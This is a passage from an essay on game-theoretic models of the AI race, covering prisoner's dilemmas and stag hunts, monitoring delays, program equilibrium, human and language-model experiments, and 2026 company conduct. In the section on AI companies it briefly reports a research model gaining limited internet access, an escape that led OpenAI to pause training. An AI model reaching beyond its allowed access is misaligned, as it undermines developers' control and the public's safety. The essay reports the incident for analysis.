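Abraham and colleagues do not assign values to the variables. As an illustration, let A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 1. If AGI were certain to arrive in the first round, two slow countries would each expect 6, and two fast ones would each expect 5. A country that went fast alone would expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6, and its slow rival would expect 3.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma because (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.6, exceeds c.

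In each round without AGI, each country also gets an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Let this return be 1 for each country if both are slow and 0.5 for each if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If h is 10%, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. Staying slow together is then worth 6 + 9 × 1 = 15. Going fast against a rival that never responded would be worth 6.6 + 9 × 2 = 24.6, so without retaliation both would race.

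Suppose that a single defection makes both countries go fast for the rest of the game. The defector has a 10% chance that AGI arrives at once, which is worth 6.6. Otherwise it gets an interim return of 2 and enters a mutual race worth 5 + 9 × 0.5 = 9.5. Defecting is therefore worth 0.1 × 6.6 + 0.9 × (2 + 9.5), or about 11. This is less than 15, so the threat deters defection.

If h is 50%, staying slow together is worth 7 and defecting is worth 7.05. Cooperation fails because AGI too often arrives before the rival can respond. With these payoffs, the threat of retaliation no longer deters defection once h exceeds about 48%.

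A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a year. If noticing and responding takes a year, cooperation fails, as above. If it takes a month, the chance of AGI arriving in each round falls to about 5.6%. Even with the interim returns cut to a twelfth to match the shorter round, staying slow together is worth 7.4 and defecting is worth 5.9. Faster detection and response restore cooperation, even though AGI is just as close and valuable as before.

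The model keeps h constant, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If h rose over time, cooperation could unravel. If both countries knew the date on which retaliation would stop deterring a defection, they would expect cooperation to end then. They would therefore have no reason to cooperate in the round before, or in any earlier round, just as when the last round is known. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore helps to restrain the countries. So does the prospect of great harm from a catastrophe. If c were above 1.6, a final round in which AGI was certain to arrive would be a stag hunt, and mutual restraint could last to the end.

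### When rivals can see each other slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed, and its progress sets a safety threshold. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capabilities exceed the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm can race, or it can "pace" itself by advancing no faster than the threshold.

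At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress still lowers its profits. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two amounts divide the possible levels of risk into three regions. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

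| Risk from racing | What is stable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

The risk is an average rate per unit of time that accounts for the risk growing as the firms move further past the threshold. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

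In the lowest region the firms are in deadlock, since both earn more by racing together than by pacing together. In the middle region, the game depends on what they can see. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.7 above the threshold and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For each unit of starting profit, the total values are:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 0.40 (R) | 0.27 (S) |
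| Firm races | 0.45 (T) | 0.37 (P) |

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if each firm can see the other speed up and respond immediately. If the firms had to commit in advance, a firm that sped up alone would get 0.45, more than the 0.40 it would get from pacing together. But if the other firm can respond immediately, speeding up leads to a mutual race worth 0.37, so neither firm has a reason to speed up first.

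But AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that races in secret builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival starts racing too. In the example, pacing fails if the delay is longer than about 0.2 units of time, in which the profits of a firm racing alone grow by about a third. Above the upper boundary, firms can keep pacing however long the delay is, but they can also end up racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

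Their race has no finishing line, though. A firm that gets ahead earns more, but its rival can always respond. If a hidden lead could become decisive, as in the RAND model, the delay would matter even more.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each firm decides only when to stop for good. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop no later than a firm would if it believed its rival was about to stop. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

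In the next version of the model, each firm suspects the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first, and stopping at once may no longer be an equilibrium. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

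### Players who can predict or read each other

Retaliation always comes after a defection. If players could foresee each other's moves, they might cooperate even in a single round.

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed an idea he called superrationality. He argued that two players who reason in exactly the same way will make the same choice, so they will either both cooperate or both defect. Since mutual cooperation is better for both, he concluded that they should cooperate.

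Cooperating can be the better choice even if the players are not perfect copies. With the usual payoffs, if q is the chance that the other player makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting. Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Critics reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting still leaves a player better off, whatever the other has decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this dispute to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act on what a choice reveals or only on what it causes. Philosophers remain divided on both. To rely on superrationality, Washington would have to believe that Beijing reasons the same way it does, and treat its own restraint as evidence that Beijing will show restraint too.

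Moshe Tennenholtz's "Program equilibrium" (2004) avoids that dispute by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. If both submit the same program, one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, they are in equilibrium, because a player who switches to a different program gets mutual defection at best. But any difference in the code, even one that doesn't affect behaviour, prevents cooperation.

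Mihaly Barasz and colleagues removed that weakness in "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (2014). Their program looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. When two such programs meet, each one's cooperation depends on a proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that such a proof is possible despite this circularity. Under the theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove that this implication holds, so it can prove that both programs cooperate, and they do. The programs can have different code, and an opponent that always defects cannot exploit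 them.

These results assume that each player can read all of the other's code, that the programs have enough computing power to find the proofs, and that the code a player inspects is the code that will run. The last assumption is the hardest to meet outside a computer. The encyclopedia suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public, but it also raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a declared intention once the player would gain by ignoring it. A government can publish a law that commits it to pause for as long as its rival does, then repeal it after the rival has paused.

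## How people, AI models and AI companies have behaved

Some people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemma experiments, although in theory nobody should. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. In the one-shot versions, between 5% and 42% of players cooperated by their seventh game, depending on the payoffs.

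Higher stakes don't seem to change how people play very much. Contestants on an American game show played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for sums from $200 to potentially more than $22,000, and the size of the prize made no significant difference to their choices. Both players defected in nearly a quarter of the 117 games, leaving almost $100,000 unclaimed.

Repetition helps, but mostly after practice. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate how many players would cooperate in the opening round, given the chance that each round leads to another:

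| | 10.5% chance | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners respond only weakly to the prospect of future rounds. Governments will not have fifteen AI races in which to gain experience, so the first row may be the closest comparison.

Even experienced players often fail to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. In their seventh game, 49% of players cooperated when cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it was not. A better predictor of cooperation is how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. Take the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose the other player will either always defect or cooperate until betrayed. If each round counts half as much as the one before, a player must be certain that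 the other will cooperate until betrayed. If each round counts 0.6 times as much, the required confidence falls to 50%, and at 0.9 times it is only 6%. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where the required confidence was low. Where it was above 50%, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games.

### What the players think they are playing

In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported that the name of a game can affect cooperation more than who is playing it. They had American students, and then Israeli pilots, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. In the first round, about a third of the students cooperated in the "Wall Street Game" and about two-thirds in the "Community Game". Predictions by people who knew the players did not distinguish the cooperators from the defectors.

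*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold, 2023) cites two later studies that confirmed the effect and four that did not. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership*, by Cartwright and Drouvelis, found the reverse in a game where one player moves first. People contributed more when it was called the Wall Street game, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of each other.

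Expectations also seem to explain the original effect. When experimenters let only one of the two players choose, or had the players move in turn, the game's name stopped mattering. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, asked people how much of 100 units they would put into a shared pot. The average was 57 in "The Teamwork Game" and 41 in "The Paying Taxes Game". People also expected others to give more in "The Teamwork Game", and those with the same expectations gave similar amounts whether or not they thought of the game as teamwork.

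Such expectations should make no difference in a true prisoner's dilemma. But many players apparently want to cooperate with a cooperator even when it costs them money, so a game that is a prisoner's dilemma in cash is a stag hunt by their own ranking of the outcomes.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants play rival companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

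The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid 1 point to each player if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6. A single round is therefore deadlock, since both players earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who tied faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

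This makes a little cheating very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60%, and each player is either always safe or unsafe exactly once. The first player's expected earnings are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival unsafe once |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 8.6 |
| Unsafe once | 103 | 56 |

One unsafe round is enough to win the prize and carries a setback risk of only 6.7%, so the choice between no unsafe rounds and one is a prisoner's dilemma. Against a rival who is unsafe once, a player does better by being unsafe twice, and so on until both are unsafe in every round and each has an expected payoff of only 27.

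If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the same race would be a stag hunt. Being unsafe throughout against a safe rival earns about 49, less than the 59 from mutual safety. Players who would never abandon safety altogether may still commit a small violation, so an agreement that catches only large violations could fail.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels. When the maximum risk was 10%, a condition the researchers added later, the figure was 64%, a significant difference.

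The better-known findings come from exploratory analysis. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one, a pattern that resembles tit for tat. The link was weaker in the regression specified in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, and it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a mutually safe round, players who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but the effect was significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The pattern tended to reverse among players who had just made an unsafe move. The analysis also cannot show that being behind caused players to act differently, since a player's position depends on earlier choices.

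The experiment also leaves out shared harm, which mostly determines whether a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is the better model. In the experiment, a setback hurts only the player who has it, whereas a loss of control over superintelligence would hurt both sides. When the maximum risk is 90%, a player can even do well by staying half a step behind and letting the rival face the danger, a strategy that would not protect anyone from a shared catastrophe.

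### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people had chosen unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 was at 33%, and GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%.

Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the human and model games into eleven common patterns of play, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, so its behaviour changed with risk much more than people's did.

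It is also unclear how well models keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it could reconstruct the current state of the race in only 37% of tests, update it after a move in 22%, and calculate an expected payoff in 17%. A model can therefore make sensible-looking moves without tracking who is ahead. The researchers did not run this test on the seven main models, which may track the game better.

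*GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, covers more kinds of game but asks for only one decision in each. Its 1,535 scenarios, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a catalogue of AI risks, include military escalation and election manipulation. Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves. On average they chose the action that was best for both players combined in 61% of cases:

| Game | Best joint choice, average | Lowest and highest model |
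|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast), 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast), 85% (Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B) |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% (Qwen3 8B), 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) |

Presentation also affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories cut the rate of jointly best choices by about 11 percentage points. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Telling the models that a trusted mediator had recommended a move raised the overall rate of jointly best choices by 31 points. But in chicken, messages between the players raised collisions from 6% to 26%, because models often went straight ahead when told that the other side would give way.

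Neither project shows how a deployed system would act, because the models had nothing to gain or lose and no developer or customer had given them a job. Instructions can outweigh everything else. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 points, depending on the model. The behaviour of an AI system advising a government would also depend heavily on who wrote its instructions.

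### AI companies in 2026

Outsiders can't see the companies' payoffs and have to infer them from behaviour. This is difficult because a company that expects its rivals to race will race too, whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Outsiders could tell the two apart only by seeing whether the company kept racing after a rival had really stopped, and in 2026 no leading company stopped for long enough for them to find out.

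Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause fits both games, since pausing alone is the worst outcome in each. It also fits plain commercial interest, because a pause costs revenue. Critics blamed the company rather than the game. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

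"Pacing the Frontier", a July statement by AI company staff, is easier to read as a move in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Employees cannot commit their employers, so the statement can only reassure rival companies, and reassurance matters in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Staff can also change the payoffs if they are willing to leave, because a company gains less from racing if it loses researchers by doing so.

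OpenAI has twice paused alone. In August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, a research model had gained limited internet access.

A strict prisoner's dilemma does not predict such pauses, and neither does a stag hunt in which rivals keep racing. The harmony game fits better, at least for those few weeks. An escaped model could have hurt OpenAI whatever its competitors did, and a twelve-day delay was unlikely to lose it the race. The same reasoning would not give a company reason to pause for a year. It also does not require much concern for the public, because a serious accident would be bad for business.

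In September the discussion turned to slowing down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12, and the heads of rival companies responded. The Associated Press reported that month that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

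If Amodei's request was sincere, it is evidence against deadlock, but it fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Talks alone could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would also need a way to enforce any agreement. Altman's position makes most sense for safety work that benefits a company even if its rivals do none.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit treats cooperation as harmful, whereas the prisoner's dilemma is usually used to argue for it. Companies that fix prices also face a prisoner's dilemma, because they profit if all of them keep prices high but each is tempted to undercut the rest. Antitrust law exists to keep them defecting, because their customers benefit. A joint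 slowdown could likewise let the leading companies spend less on new models while charging the same for old ones.

In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Rules that are expensive to follow would burden newcomers more than incumbents. But this motive and a real fear of catastrophe can coexist, and public support for a slowdown is consistent with both. The companies' motives would be clearer from whether they accepted limits on their own most advanced training and let outsiders check compliance. Such checks would also matter for cooperation, given Fudenberg and Koh's result that hidden models can undermine mutual restraint.

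Antitrust risk may keep the companies racing, since it discourages the conversations they would need to coordinate in a stag hunt. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption for the companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that the language of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. People who believe a rival is rushing ahead have a reason to cut corners on safety and less reason to talk to that rival. The rival sees them speed up and does the same. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh applied this argument to the United States and China. He argued that the evidence that they are racing to superintelligence is weak, but that talk of such a race could help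 bring it about.

The experiments partly support this. A game's name can change what people expect of each other, and people who see a rival act unsafely tend to do the same. However, Fernández Domingos and Han told all their participants that they were competing for "technological supremacy". No second group played the same game under another description, so it is unknown how much of the unsafe play was due to the word "race".

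The usual reply is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. AI companies compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and calling it something else would not make a military advantage less valuable. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real competition, but they argued for describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

Describing the AI race differently will not stop it if it is a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is a stag hunt, leaders who keep telling the public that the other side will never stop are helping to make that true.
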